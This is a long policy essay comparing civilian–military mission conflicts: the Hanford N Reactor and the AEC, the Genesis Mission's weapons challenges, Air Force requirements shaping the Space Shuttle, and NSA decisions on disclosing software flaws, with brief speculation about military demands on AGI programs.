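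Some engineers hoped that one reactor could serve both weapons and civilian power. The N Reactor at Hanford, Washington, started up at the end of 1963 and made plutonium for weapons. From 1966, a public utility also used the reactor's waste steam to generate electricity, about 800 megawatts at full output. Congress had argued for years over whether the government should be in the power business.

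Plutonium and electricity production call for different refueling schedules. Weapons designers want plutonium with little plutonium-240, which makes a bomb harder to design and builds up the longer fuel stays in the reactor. Operators therefore remove fuel early to make weapons-grade plutonium, but leave it in as long as they can to make cheap electricity, because each replacement costs money. The N Reactor could generate power for sale on either schedule, but no schedule was ideal for both products. It stopped in January 1987, and the United States never built another dual-purpose reactor on that scale.

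### The conflict that the 1974 split settled

The AEC also had a conflict unrelated to weapons, because the 1954 act made it responsible both for encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and for judging whether the industry's reactors were safe. By the early 1970s critics argued that the agency's enthusiasm for new plants made it a poor regulator, and hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed disagreements among its own experts.

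Congress settled that conflict in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the AEC and separated regulation from promotion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over nearly everything else, including both civilian reactor research and the production of nuclear weapons. Congress also ordered a study of whether to move the weapons work to the Defense Department, but the officials who carried it out recommended no change. The Energy Department absorbed all of ERDA in 1977.

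The weapons program got its own administration more than twenty years later, because of security concerns. In 1999 a congressional inquiry accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and a presidential panel blamed the Energy Department's management. Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which began work in March 2000. The NNSA runs the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories and the factories that build warheads. It is semi-autonomous, meaning its staff take orders from its administrator and the energy secretary but not from the department's other officials. This protects weapons work from interference by the rest of the department, but Congress gave civilian science no similar protection from the weapons program.

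### Why the easily measured task gains effort

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why an organization with two tasks can neglect one of them without anyone intending it. Their article, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, describes a principal, such as an employer, who wants an agent, such as a worker, to do several jobs. The principal can observe only results, not effort, and can measure some results better than others. If doing more of one job makes another harder, rewarding the one that is easier to measure draws effort away from the other. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

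The following numbers are an invented illustration. A laboratory divides its effort between weapons work, *w*, and civilian research, *c*. Its staff take professional pride in both, worth 6 points for each unit of effort. Officials can count finished weapons components, so they add a bonus of *b* points for each unit of weapons work. They have no reliable yearly measure of civilian research, so it earns no bonus. The staff choose *w* and *c* to make this total as large as possible:

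(6 + *b*)*w* + 6*c* − ½(*w*² + *c*² + *wc*)

The last part is the cost of effort. Because it contains *wc*, each kind of work becomes more costly when the staff are already busy with the other. The staff do each kind of work until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives two equations:

6 + *b* = *w* + ½*c*

6 = *c* + ½*w*

Solving them gives *w* = 4 + (4/3)*b* and *c* = 4 − (2/3)*b*. In the last column of the table, a unit of weapons work is worth 1 to the public and a unit of civilian research is worth 3.

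| Bonus for weapons work | Weapons effort | Civilian effort | Total effort | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The staff work harder as the bonus rises, and the output officials can measure triples. Civilian research stops, although nobody has told the staff to abandon it. Under these assumptions, the bonus raises the total value of the work if a unit of civilian research is worth less than twice a unit of weapons work, and lowers it if civilian research is worth more than that.

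Holmström and Milgrom also worked out the best size for such a bonus. With the costs above, their formula becomes:

*b* = (*V*w − ½*V*c) / (1 + ¾*rs*²)

Here *V*w is the value of a unit of weapons work, *V*c is the value of a unit of civilian work, *r* is how much the staff dislike risk, and *s*² is how much luck affects the weapons measure. Officials subtract half of *V*c because each extra unit of weapons work displaces half a unit of civilian work. If *V*w is 1 and *V*c is 3, the numerator is negative, so the officials should pay no bonus, however accurately they can count components.

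The AEC partly fits the model. The president approved targets for warhead production and the armed forces could count what arrived, while the benefits of basic physics or cheaper electricity might take decades to appear. But the AEC could count civilian power plants too, and Congress may simply have valued weapons more in the 1950s, in which case spending more on them was a choice rather than a distortion. The model predicts neglect only when the measurable task attracts more effort than its value justifies, which is hard to show from budgets alone. One remedy in the article is to give easily measured tasks to one agent and the rest to another, but Congress declined to divide the AEC's missions this way in 1974.

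### The Genesis Mission's aims and money

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. It puts weapons and civilian research on shared infrastructure, the American Science and Security Platform, which connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and instruments. The mission's staff are to train AI models on the government's scientific data and build agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The mission is neither an AGI program nor defense-led. The energy secretary carries it out, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies.

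The Department of Energy's launch announcement, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), listed energy, discovery science and national security as the mission's three aims. The national security aim included the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile and faster development of "defense-ready materials". The department also aimed to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

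More than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission by July 2026, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Smith (2026), in *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*, also mentions a $1 billion partnership with Japan. Companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing and other help by November. But both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis work in three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting its impact.

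The Pentagon was on track to commit over $200 million to the Genesis Mission in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). If both sums belong to the $5 billion total, they make up around 30 percent of it. The 2027 sum is nearly three times the Senate's proposed ceiling for the Energy Department offices. This money would not necessarily pay for weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, named quantum computing and biomanufacturing as reasons for the collaboration, and the White House lists the Pentagon as a partner in drug discovery and the early detection of disease outbreaks.

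Most of the projects that officials have described are civilian. The energy secretary announced 278 of them in July. In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, for work that includes a computer model of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures, enzyme design and the mapping of geothermal reservoirs (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). Even the weapons laboratories have civilian work. Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects in fields such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, 2026).

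### Weapons on the list of challenges

In February 2026 the Department of Energy named 26 national challenges around which the Genesis Mission organizes its work. The number that concern weapons depends on how they are counted. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, counted three on nuclear weapons and deterrence. Eight fall within the NNSA's field. Three of those eight are about detecting nuclear threats, safeguarding materials or tracing them to their source, and the other five would help the NNSA design, build or maintain weapons. The department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* promised new weapons systems "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost" under one of those five.

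An expanded list of 33 followed in July. Three of its entries are directly about making weapons or their materials, so the weapons share of the list fell from about 19 percent to 9 percent. But February's weapons entries concerned nuclear weapons, whereas one of July's also covers conventional ones. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* describes how the Pentagon and the Energy Department would use AI agents to design, simulate and certify components and "full systems", and cut development from years to months. Another entry calls for AI-designed methods of purifying plutonium. The lists contain goals, not budgets, so a single weapons entry could receive more money than several civilian ones.

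A Department of Energy fact sheet describes joint teams from the department's offices and the NNSA, with "shared governance". Such cooperation could help a fusion researcher who needs a weapons laboratory's supercomputer. It also brings the weapons and civilian missions closer together than the 1999 law did, and the sheet includes no rule for deciding which mission gets priority when both need the same machine.

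### Aires Tide and the Pentagon's plan

On 24 June 2026 the nuclear weapons agency announced Aires Tide, a "proof-of-concept flight test vehicle" that officials call the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform (NNSA, 2026). Engineers at the three weapons laboratories and the agency's Kansas City plant designed it with AI and the supercomputers Venado and El Capitan, and made it with 3D printing. In May they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet at an Army proving ground in Utah.

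The agency does not call Aires Tide a weapon, and its announcement mentions no warhead. The agency says the product was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing, but it does not name the product it used for comparison or make clear how much of the gain came from AI and how much from 3D printing. The link to weapons work is strong even if the vehicle carried nothing, because the agency's business is nuclear weapons and it says data from the flights will improve future systems made the same way.

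The multitask model offers one explanation of why Aires Tide came first. Trump's order gave the energy secretary 270 days, until 21 August, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one national challenge. It is easier to show success with a vehicle that falls from an aircraft on schedule than with a new account of the causes of chronic disease. But the weapons laboratories also had the supercomputers, factories and experienced design teams to produce something quickly, and officials have not said whether they counted Aires Tide toward the deadline. One early product is not enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

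The Pentagon also plans to use the platform directly. In the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January, the Department of War (2026) commits to "support and leverage" the platform, with the stated aim of giving fighting forces and weapons developers the full benefit of American computing and innovation. The same strategy demands models without usage policies that limit lawful military uses. The plan leaves open how much computing time the armed forces will get and who will settle competing requests.

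### Drift or declared design

Trump made national security part of the Genesis Mission from the start. In his order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and listed stronger national security among its purposes. The order counts "production plants" and "national security sites" among the mission's resources and refers to the platform's "national security and competitiveness mission". On the same day, the head of the NNSA said his agency would use AI to strengthen the country's deterrents. Aires Tide and the Pentagon's plan to use the platform therefore both fit the mission's declared design.

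Some evidence points the other way. The order named six priority fields for the first challenges, none of them weapons: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and microelectronics. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) compared the program to Apollo, not the Manhattan Project. Someone who read only that release could reasonably have expected a civilian program. But Trump introduced the six fields with "including", let other agencies propose more challenges, and told the energy secretary to revise the list every year. The order's broad language permits the July expansion to conventional weapons, which publicly followed that procedure.

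The mission could still drift in later years. The first year's division of computing time would give outsiders a baseline, but the Federal Register text does not require anyone to publish it. Trump asked for an annual report on the platform's capabilities, users, partnerships and results, including "measurable scientific advances" and prototypes. He did not ask how much of the work was military or set a minimum for civilian research. The energy secretary could triple the weapons laboratories' share of the platform without breaking the order's terms.

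## Air Force requirements in the design of the Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle, a reusable winged spacecraft, from 1981 to 2011. Civilians ran the program and said they aimed to make spaceflight cheap and routine. But the Air Force strongly influenced the vehicle's shape, because around 1970 NASA needed a military customer more than the Air Force needed a new spacecraft. NASA accepted the Air Force's technical requirements in return for its support. The military had not hired away NASA's engineers, as the German Army had done with the rocket clubs, and NASA had no weapons division like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

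### Why NASA needed the Air Force

After the Moon landings, NASA hoped to build a space station, a shuttle to supply it and eventually a ship to Mars. President Nixon thought this too expensive. NASA then promoted the Shuttle as a cheaper way to launch satellites, but the Shuttle could pay off only if it launched many of them. In the early 1970s, analysts expected military and intelligence satellites to make up 35 percent of future launches, according to NASA's *The Flight of STS-1*.

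The White House's Budget Bureau compared the Shuttle with the Titan III, a single-use rocket. The Shuttle would cost more to develop and less per flight, so the savings would come years after the spending. Economists discount such delayed savings. At the 10 percent rate the bureau wanted, a dollar saved in ten years counts as about 39 cents today. The Shuttle's rate of return was the discount rate at which its savings would just cover its extra cost. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999), a history published by NASA, includes the bureau's estimates of August 1969.

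| NASA traffic | Military traffic | Average flights a year | Shuttle's rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 55 | 9% |
| High | Medium | 45 | 8% |
| Medium | Medium | 40 | 5% |
| Medium | Low | 36 | 4% |
| Low | Low | 28 | 1.5% |

The Shuttle missed the 10 percent target in every case. NASA's traffic affected the return more than the military's did. Cutting NASA's flights from high to medium lowered the return by three percentage points, and the same cut in military flights lowered it by one. But even "low" military traffic meant 15 flights a year, about half the total in the last row, and the bureau did not estimate the return with no military flights.

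NASA then hired the consulting firm Mathematica, whose economists made their case in a series of studies ending with Heiss and Morgenstern (1972), *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*. In 1971 they calculated that a fully reusable Shuttle would pay for itself if it flew 506 times between 1978 and 1990. NASA forecast 736 flights. If 35 percent of those were military, losing them would have left about 478, fewer than the 506 needed. Most of the projected savings also depended on the untested idea that satellite builders could use cheaper, heavier parts once launches were cheap. Heppenheimer reports that key budget officials hardly believed a word of the study. They were right about the traffic, since the Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year.

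NASA also needed political help. In 1970 funding for the Shuttle and the station survived by narrow margins in both chambers of Congress. That December the Senate voted 50 to 26 against another attempt to remove the funding. Heppenheimer gives the Air Force much of the credit, because its interest protected NASA from the charge that the Shuttle was merely a first step to Mars. NASA had also put off the space station by then, which may have changed some votes.

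The Air Force was under less pressure. It had wanted military spaceplanes since the 1950s, and the history *Developing the Space Shuttle* lists reconnaissance, attacks on satellites and weapons delivery among the uses the Air Force studied. The government had canceled both Air Force projects for putting astronauts in orbit, the second in 1969, but the service's Titan rockets worked. Grant Hansen, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, said in 1970 that the service did not consider the Shuttle "important enough to set money aside for it".

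Another Air Force official, Michael Yarymovych, recalled telling NASA's head of human spaceflight that the Air Force would support the Shuttle only if it had a big payload bay and could return to California after one orbit. The formal negotiations took longer, but NASA accepted all of the Air Force's main requirements at a meeting in Williamsburg, Virginia, in January 1971. Under the deal, which Heppenheimer compares to a treaty between a superpower and a banana republic, the Air Force would pay for its own launch site but nothing toward developing the Shuttle.

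### The payload bay and the lift to polar orbit

A photographic spy satellite is a telescope pointed at the ground, and longer telescopes can take sharper pictures. The Air Force therefore asked for a payload bay 60 feet long. NASA cared more about width, because it planned to assemble a space station from modules about 14 feet across. In January 1970 the heads of NASA and the Air Force agreed on a bay 15 feet wide and 60 feet long.

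The length of the payload bay affected NASA's economic case for the Shuttle. When NASA asked in 1971 about a bay of 12 by 40 feet, Hansen replied that about half of the military payloads forecast for the 1980s would still need Titan-class rockets. The smaller bay would have made the vehicle cheaper, but NASA would have lost many of the flights that justified building it.

According to NASA's history essay, the bay also ruled out lifting bodies, wingless craft that get lift from the shape of the fuselage. They are lighter and simpler than winged vehicles, but engineers could not easily build one around such a large bay. Some engineers had already objected to lifting bodies. Max Faget, who designed the Mercury capsule and directed engineering at NASA's Houston center, disliked their high landing speeds and thought they would be very hard to develop.

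NASA had planned for the Shuttle to carry 25,000 pounds to a space station. The Air Force wanted it to carry 40,000 pounds into polar orbit, which passes near both poles and lets a satellite photograph almost any part of the Earth. A polar launch is harder because a rocket flying north or south doesn't gain the speed from the Earth's rotation that an eastward launch does. A Shuttle able to lift 40,000 pounds into polar orbit could lift 65,000 pounds on an eastward launch from Florida.

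Days after the Williamsburg meeting, NASA raised the planned thrust of each main engine from 415,000 to 550,000 pounds. Heppenheimer attributes the increase to the growing weight of the vehicle, which now had to carry up to 65,000 pounds of payload.

### Cross-range and the one-orbit mission

Cross-range is how far a returning spacecraft can glide to the left or right of its original path. NASA wanted 250 to 400 nautical miles, enough to reach Florida at least once a day, while the Air Force wanted 1,100.

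The Air Force's figure follows from a mission it had in mind. A Shuttle would take off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, fly once around the Earth over the poles and land where it started, about 90 minutes later. The plane of its orbit stays nearly fixed while the Earth turns underneath at 15 degrees an hour, so California moves 22.5 degrees to the east during the flight. A degree of longitude is 60 nautical miles at the equator and shrinks with the cosine of the latitude, which is 34.7 degrees at Vandenberg:

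22.5 × 60 × cos 34.7° ≈ 1,110 nautical miles

The Shuttle would have to make up that distance by gliding.

Air Force planners had several uses for a single-orbit polar flight. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, satellite film had reached Washington too late to help. A Shuttle crew could bring back pictures less than an hour old. The planners also hoped to seize a Soviet satellite and land before anyone noticed it was missing. The Register (2010) describes two reference flights, 3A and 3B, in which a Shuttle would release or recover a spy satellite on a single polar orbit. NASA also cared how far the Shuttle could glide to the side of its orbital path, because without enough range a crew that had to abandon a polar mission after one orbit would come down in the Pacific.

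Some amateur historians offer another explanation, that the government wanted to keep astronauts away from Soviet territory. They cite NRO (1971), a declassified memorandum from the files of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the spy satellites. It describes Shuttle planners designing elaborate launch paths to avoid flying over the Soviet Union. The memorandum is weak evidence about why the Air Force wanted the Shuttle to glide so far on its return, because it is about launches.

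The cross-range requirement affected the wings most. Faget had proposed short, straight wings for an orbiter that would fall through the upper atmosphere nose-high, with its broad underside forward, so that a shock wave carried off most of the heat. It would start to fly only near the ground. This orbiter could glide about 230 nautical miles sideways. Delta wings, which are triangular, produce much more lift at very high speed. In NASA's comparison, the straight-wing design produced 0.5 pounds of lift per pound of drag and the delta-wing design 1.7.

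Using that lift to glide longer at high speed makes an orbiter heat up faster and stay hot longer, and delta wings have more surface to protect. The Shuttle therefore needed more heat shielding, which made it heavier and more expensive. NASA's history essay reports that the Air Force engineer Alfred Draper and his colleagues disagreed, arguing that delta-winged vehicles heat up less than straight-winged ones. Both claims could be true, because heating depends on how steeply each vehicle descends.

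### What the Air Force did with the Shuttle

The Air Force spent between $3 billion and $4 billion on its Shuttle launch site at Vandenberg and planned a first flight there in 1986. In January of that year, the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after takeoff from Florida, killing its crew of seven. The Air Force mothballed Vandenberg's Shuttle site and officially abandoned it in 1989. No Shuttle took off from there or flew a polar orbit, so nobody flew the mission behind the 1,100-mile figure.

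The photographic part of that mission was out of date before the Shuttle first flew. In December 1976 the United States launched a satellite that sent its pictures to the ground electronically, so no film had to be brought back. By then the Shuttle's design, including its wings, had been settled for more than four years.

Ten of the Shuttle's 135 flights were dedicated to the Defense Department, two before the *Challenger* accident and eight between 1988 and 1992. The Air Force was already trying to avoid relying on one vehicle before the accident, and in 1985 it persuaded President Reagan, over NASA's objections, to let it buy ten large expendable rockets. After the accident it bought many more and moved most of its satellites to them. Duttry (1993), *Access to Space*, a case study by an Air Force officer, examines the danger of having the Shuttle as the only route to orbit and the alternatives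 that followed.

Only about 7 percent of Shuttle flights were dedicated military missions and the rest of the program stayed civilian, so NASA did not drift toward military work in the strict sense. But it went on maintaining wings and a heat shield that it had sized partly for the Air Force, even after the Air Force had mostly stopped using the Shuttle. The payload bay was more useful, carrying the Hubble Space Telescope, which is over 43 feet long, and most of the American parts of the International Space Station.

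### How much of the design was the Air Force's

By late 1971 NASA had a chance to drop much of what it had accepted from the Air Force. Budget officials proposed a smaller Shuttle and wanted to keep the Titan III for the largest spy satellites. In October 1971 Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard told NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, that the cross-range requirement might be artificial and could easily be modified. The usual account, that the Air Force imposed its own vehicle on a weak civilian agency, therefore fits the negotiations of 1970 better than the final decision.

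NASA kept the delta wings anyway. Heppenheimer describes a December 1971 memorandum in which Charles Donlan, the acting director of the Shuttle program, gave reasons unconnected with spy flights. More cross-range would give crews more places to land in an emergency and more chances to return to Florida. A delta-winged orbiter would also be steadier as it slowed from hypersonic speed, and engineers could predict its heating more accurately. Its sides would reach 600 to 800 degrees Fahrenheit, compared with 900 to 1,300 for a straight-winged orbiter.

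These are good engineering reasons, but the timing weakens them as evidence of what NASA would have chosen alone. NASA's contractors had been working to the Air Force's cross-range figure for almost a year, and returning to straight wings would have meant more delay. Faget still preferred straight wings well into 1971. If NASA had never needed the Air Force, it might have chosen delta wings for their stability, though probably with less cross-range and a lighter heat shield.

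The evidence on who set the payload bay's dimensions is also mixed. Fletcher told Packard that the diameter came mainly from NASA and the length probably from the Air Force. A year earlier, Faget had written that NASA didn't need a 15-foot diameter and suggested 12 feet. An Air Force major replied within three days that the requirement stood. Hans Mark, who served as both secretary of the Air Force and deputy administrator of NASA, said in a 1997 interview that the Shuttle was "sized to launch HEXAGON", a spy satellite (quoted on the blog tgangale1, 2014). HEXAGON's official length of about 60 feet supports Mark, since the bay was also 60 feet long. Heppenheimer gives the satellite's length as 40 feet, but he wrote before the government declassified it in 2011.

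NASA fought for the large bay at the end, when it no longer had to. Fletcher presented these options to the budget office in December 1971:

| Payload bay (feet) | Payload (pounds) | Development cost | Launch cost per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 30 | 30,000 | $4.7 billion | $220 |
| 12 × 40 | 30,000 | $4.9 billion | $223 |
| 14 × 45 | 45,000 | $5.0 billion | $167 |
| 14 × 50 | 65,000 | $5.2 billion | $115 |
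| 15 × 60 | 65,000 | $5.5 billion | $118 |

On these figures, the full-size Shuttle cost only 17 percent more to develop than the smallest. Fletcher officially recommended the 14-by-45-foot version as a compromise, but George Shultz, the budget director, chose the largest. NASA had an interest in making the big Shuttle look like a bargain, and all its estimates of launch costs proved far too low. The options can't be used to estimate the cost of the cross-range, because NASA had already ruled out straight wings.

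The Air Force had the most influence on the length of the payload bay, the payload capacity to polar orbit and the 1,100-mile cross-range requirement. NASA had its own reasons for wanting the bay's width and, by the end, the delta wings.

### What the requirements might be for AGI

No AGI program has yet negotiated with a military customer, so any parallel with the Shuttle is inference. Four requests seem likely.

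A defense ministry would probably want the model on classified networks. The program would then need separate data centers and cleared staff, much as the Air Force needed its own Shuttle launch site. The developers might not see how the model behaved on those networks, so they could miss faults that civilian users would have reported.

It might also want a model that works without a network connection, on a ship or in a vehicle. The model would have to run on the onboard computers, which favors a smaller one, and so would its safeguards.

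A defense sponsor of an AGI program might ask for a model that never refuses requests, which is close to a demand in the Pentagon's AI strategy. It might also supply its own tests, such as planning the movement of supplies. Researchers would work to improve scores on those tests, and a target score could stay in place after the mission behind it was dropped, as the Air Force's cross-range requirement for the Shuttle did.

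The parallel is weakest on shared design. NASA could afford only one orbiter design, so every civilian crew flew with wings designed to meet Air Force requirements. An AGI program could train one general model and then cheaply make a military version in post-training. Most of the four requests could apply only to that version. They would affect civilian users if managers decided that keeping two versions was too much trouble, or if military needs determined the size of the original model and its training data.

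Who pays for a requirement may matter as much as the engineering. The Air Force would not have paid for the extra heat shielding, so it had little reason to ask whether it needed 1,100 miles. Packard's doubts came nine months after NASA had agreed to the figure. The director of a civilian AGI program could charge the armed forces the full cost of each requirement, including researchers' time, and ask them to justify it again every year. NASA could not insist on such terms in 1971, and an AGI program that depended on votes from the military's supporters in Congress might not be able to either.

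## Attack and defense missions in signals intelligence agencies

A signals intelligence agency intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers. Its missions conflict every time its staff find a serious flaw in widely used software, whereas NASA settled most of its conflict with the Air Force once, while the Shuttle was being designed. The agency can report the flaw to the software's maker, who can repair it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to spy. It has to choose because a repair protects the agency's targets as well as its own country's citizens.

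An agency that knows of a security flaw can either exploit it or have it fixed. Officials call this an equities decision, after the competing interests, or equities, that the agency weighs. A flaw the maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day because the maker has had zero days to repair it, and an exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw. General AI models are already good at finding flaws, so a state AGI project would constantly face the same choice.

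### Two jobs at the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA) has had both attack and defense missions since the 1950s. Besides spying, it protects the government's classified networks. Its cryptographers also advise the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that writes federal security standards, which companies around the world adopt. Since 2010 the NSA's director has also led Cyber Command, which carries out military cyberattacks.

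Attack and defense work can help each other, because people who break codes know how codes fail. In the 1970s the NSA helped indirectly with part of the Data Encryption Standard that later proved unusually resistant to an attack not yet publicly known. But the agency also persuaded IBM, the designer, that a shorter key would be enough, which made the standard easier to break by trying every key.

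### The weakened random-number standard

Encryption needs random numbers, because an eavesdropper who can guess a key can read the messages it protects. In 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating them. NSA staff had written one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, and pressed for its inclusion. It relied on two fixed values that the NSA supplied. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the values could hold a matching secret number and use it to predict the output. They did not claim that the NSA had done so.

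Six years later, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the agency had worked to weaken commercial encryption and had come to control the writing of this standard. The program cost about $250 million a year. Within days, NIST told users to stop using the method, and in 2014 it withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. The NSA has not confirmed that it held a secret key, but its research director wrote in 2015 that the agency should have dropped the method as soon as outsiders showed the danger.

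NSA officials use the phrase "nobody but us" for an advantage that they believe no rival can use. Dual_EC_DRBG seemed to fit, since only the holder of the secret could predict the numbers. But in 2015 the firewall maker Juniper Networks announced that someone had tampered with its code. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced one of the method's fixed values, apparently with one whose secret the intruder knew. That would have let the intruder exploit a weakness that perhaps only the NSA could have used before.

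Of the cases in this section, Dual_EC_DRBG comes closest to mission drift. Spying was always an open part of the NSA's work, but companies trusted the agency's advice on standards because they took it to be defensive. If the reports are right, staff used the defensive role for an offensive purpose without telling the people who relied on that advice.

### The stolen Windows exploit

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA. One tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue a month later.

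On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment, used EternalBlue to spread through more than 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and care trusts in England. NotPetya followed in June and destroyed data at companies around the world, causing damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

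In the NSA's defense, Microsoft had patched the flaw two months before WannaCry, and the victims had not installed the patch. NotPetya also had other ways to spread. But if the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, every Windows computer sold since would have come with the patch. Even an agency that correctly judged a flaw too obscure for anyone else to discover could have lost it to a theft like this one.

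### Advice to separate, followed by a merger

After the Snowden leaks, President Obama appointed five outside advisers to a Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies. In December 2013 they recommended that the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, become a separate agency within the Defense Department. They thought that the NSA's attack and defense missions conflicted, or at least appeared to, and that companies would be slow to trust a defensive office inside a spy agency. They also wanted different people to lead the NSA and Cyber Command. They advised the government to have software flaws repaired in almost all cases. It could briefly delay a repair to collect urgent intelligence, but only after senior officials from several departments had reviewed the decision.

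Obama kept one leader for the NSA and Cyber Command and left the defensive arm inside the NSA. In February 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, announced that the agency would merge its signals intelligence and defensive arms into a single Directorate of Operations, the opposite of what had been advised. He argued that attackers and defenders needed the same knowledge and should work side by side. In 2019 the agency created a Cybersecurity Directorate, which gave defense its own division again, under the same director as signals intelligence.

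The merger was public, so it was not drift in the strict sense. Outsiders can't tell whether it shifted effort toward attack, because the budgets of the two missions are secret. The NSA has done some visible defensive work since then. In January 2020 it reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft and, for the first time, allowed the company to credit it publicly.

### Who decides whether to report a flaw

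The White House published the charter of its existing Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) on 15 November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) links the release to demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers leak. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* adds the wider complaint that the government was exploiting flaws when it should have been warning the makers.

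An agency that finds a new flaw submits it to an Equities Review Board. Its members come from the departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and Defense, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Office of Management and Budget. Other agencies can join when a flaw affects them. The NSA is the board's secretariat, so it handles the paperwork on flaws that it may have submitted itself. Members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, its value for intelligence, and the harm to American companies and alliances if the secret came out. They try to reach consensus and vote if they can't, and a department that loses can appeal through the National Security Council. The board has to reconsider each withheld flaw every year.

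The exceptions are large. Sensitive operations and agreements with foreign partners or private companies can keep a flaw away from the board. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside firm to open a dead gunman's iPhone, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

Congress has required annual reports on the process since 2019, but the public part is short. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had withheld in earlier years, and did not say how many it kept. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but that figure may include flaws it used before disclosing them.

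Britain's GCHQ both spies and defends. Its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), opened in 2016 and deals openly with companies. In 2018 GCHQ published its equities process, which it uses to decide whether to disclose the security flaws it finds or keep them secret. The process starts from a presumption of disclosure. Technical experts from across the British intelligence agencies make the first judgment. Harder cases go to a board, usually chaired by someone from the NCSC, which other departments join as needed. The NCSC's chief executive leads the committee that oversees the process, and the office of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, checks it from outside. The process does not cover flaws that an ally has already reviewed and shared, or flaws in products their makers no longer support.

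The British process gives defenders the leading role, while the American one gives permanent seats to several departments that don't spy. But those departments, such as the Treasury and Commerce, have to judge a flaw largely on facts that the intelligence agencies supply.

### How long a secret flaw stays secret

Suppose that other people rediscover a withheld flaw with probability *r* in any year. The chance that nobody finds it for *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*, so the chance that somebody does is:

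1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

The best-known low estimate of *r* comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation. They studied 207 exploits from a private collection and found that outsiders had publicly disclosed about 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws after a year. In a Harvard paper the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers and Android phones, and put rediscovery at 15 to 20 percent a year. The 50 percent row in the table is a hypothetical rate for a world in which AI makes it easy to search for flaws.

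| Yearly rediscovery rate | One flaw, within 3 years | One flaw, within 5 years | At least one of ten flaws, within 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 16% | 25% | 44% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 88% | 97% | over 99% |

Both estimates have known biases. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it became public, and a foreign spy service that found the same flaw would have kept quiet, so 5.7 percent is probably too low. Herr and his colleagues studied researchers who often used similar tools to search the same popular products for flaws that would earn rewards. An intelligence agency may hold flaws that fewer people would come across, so their figure may be too high for its stock. The formula also assumes that *r* is constant and that the flaws are independent, and either assumption could be wrong.

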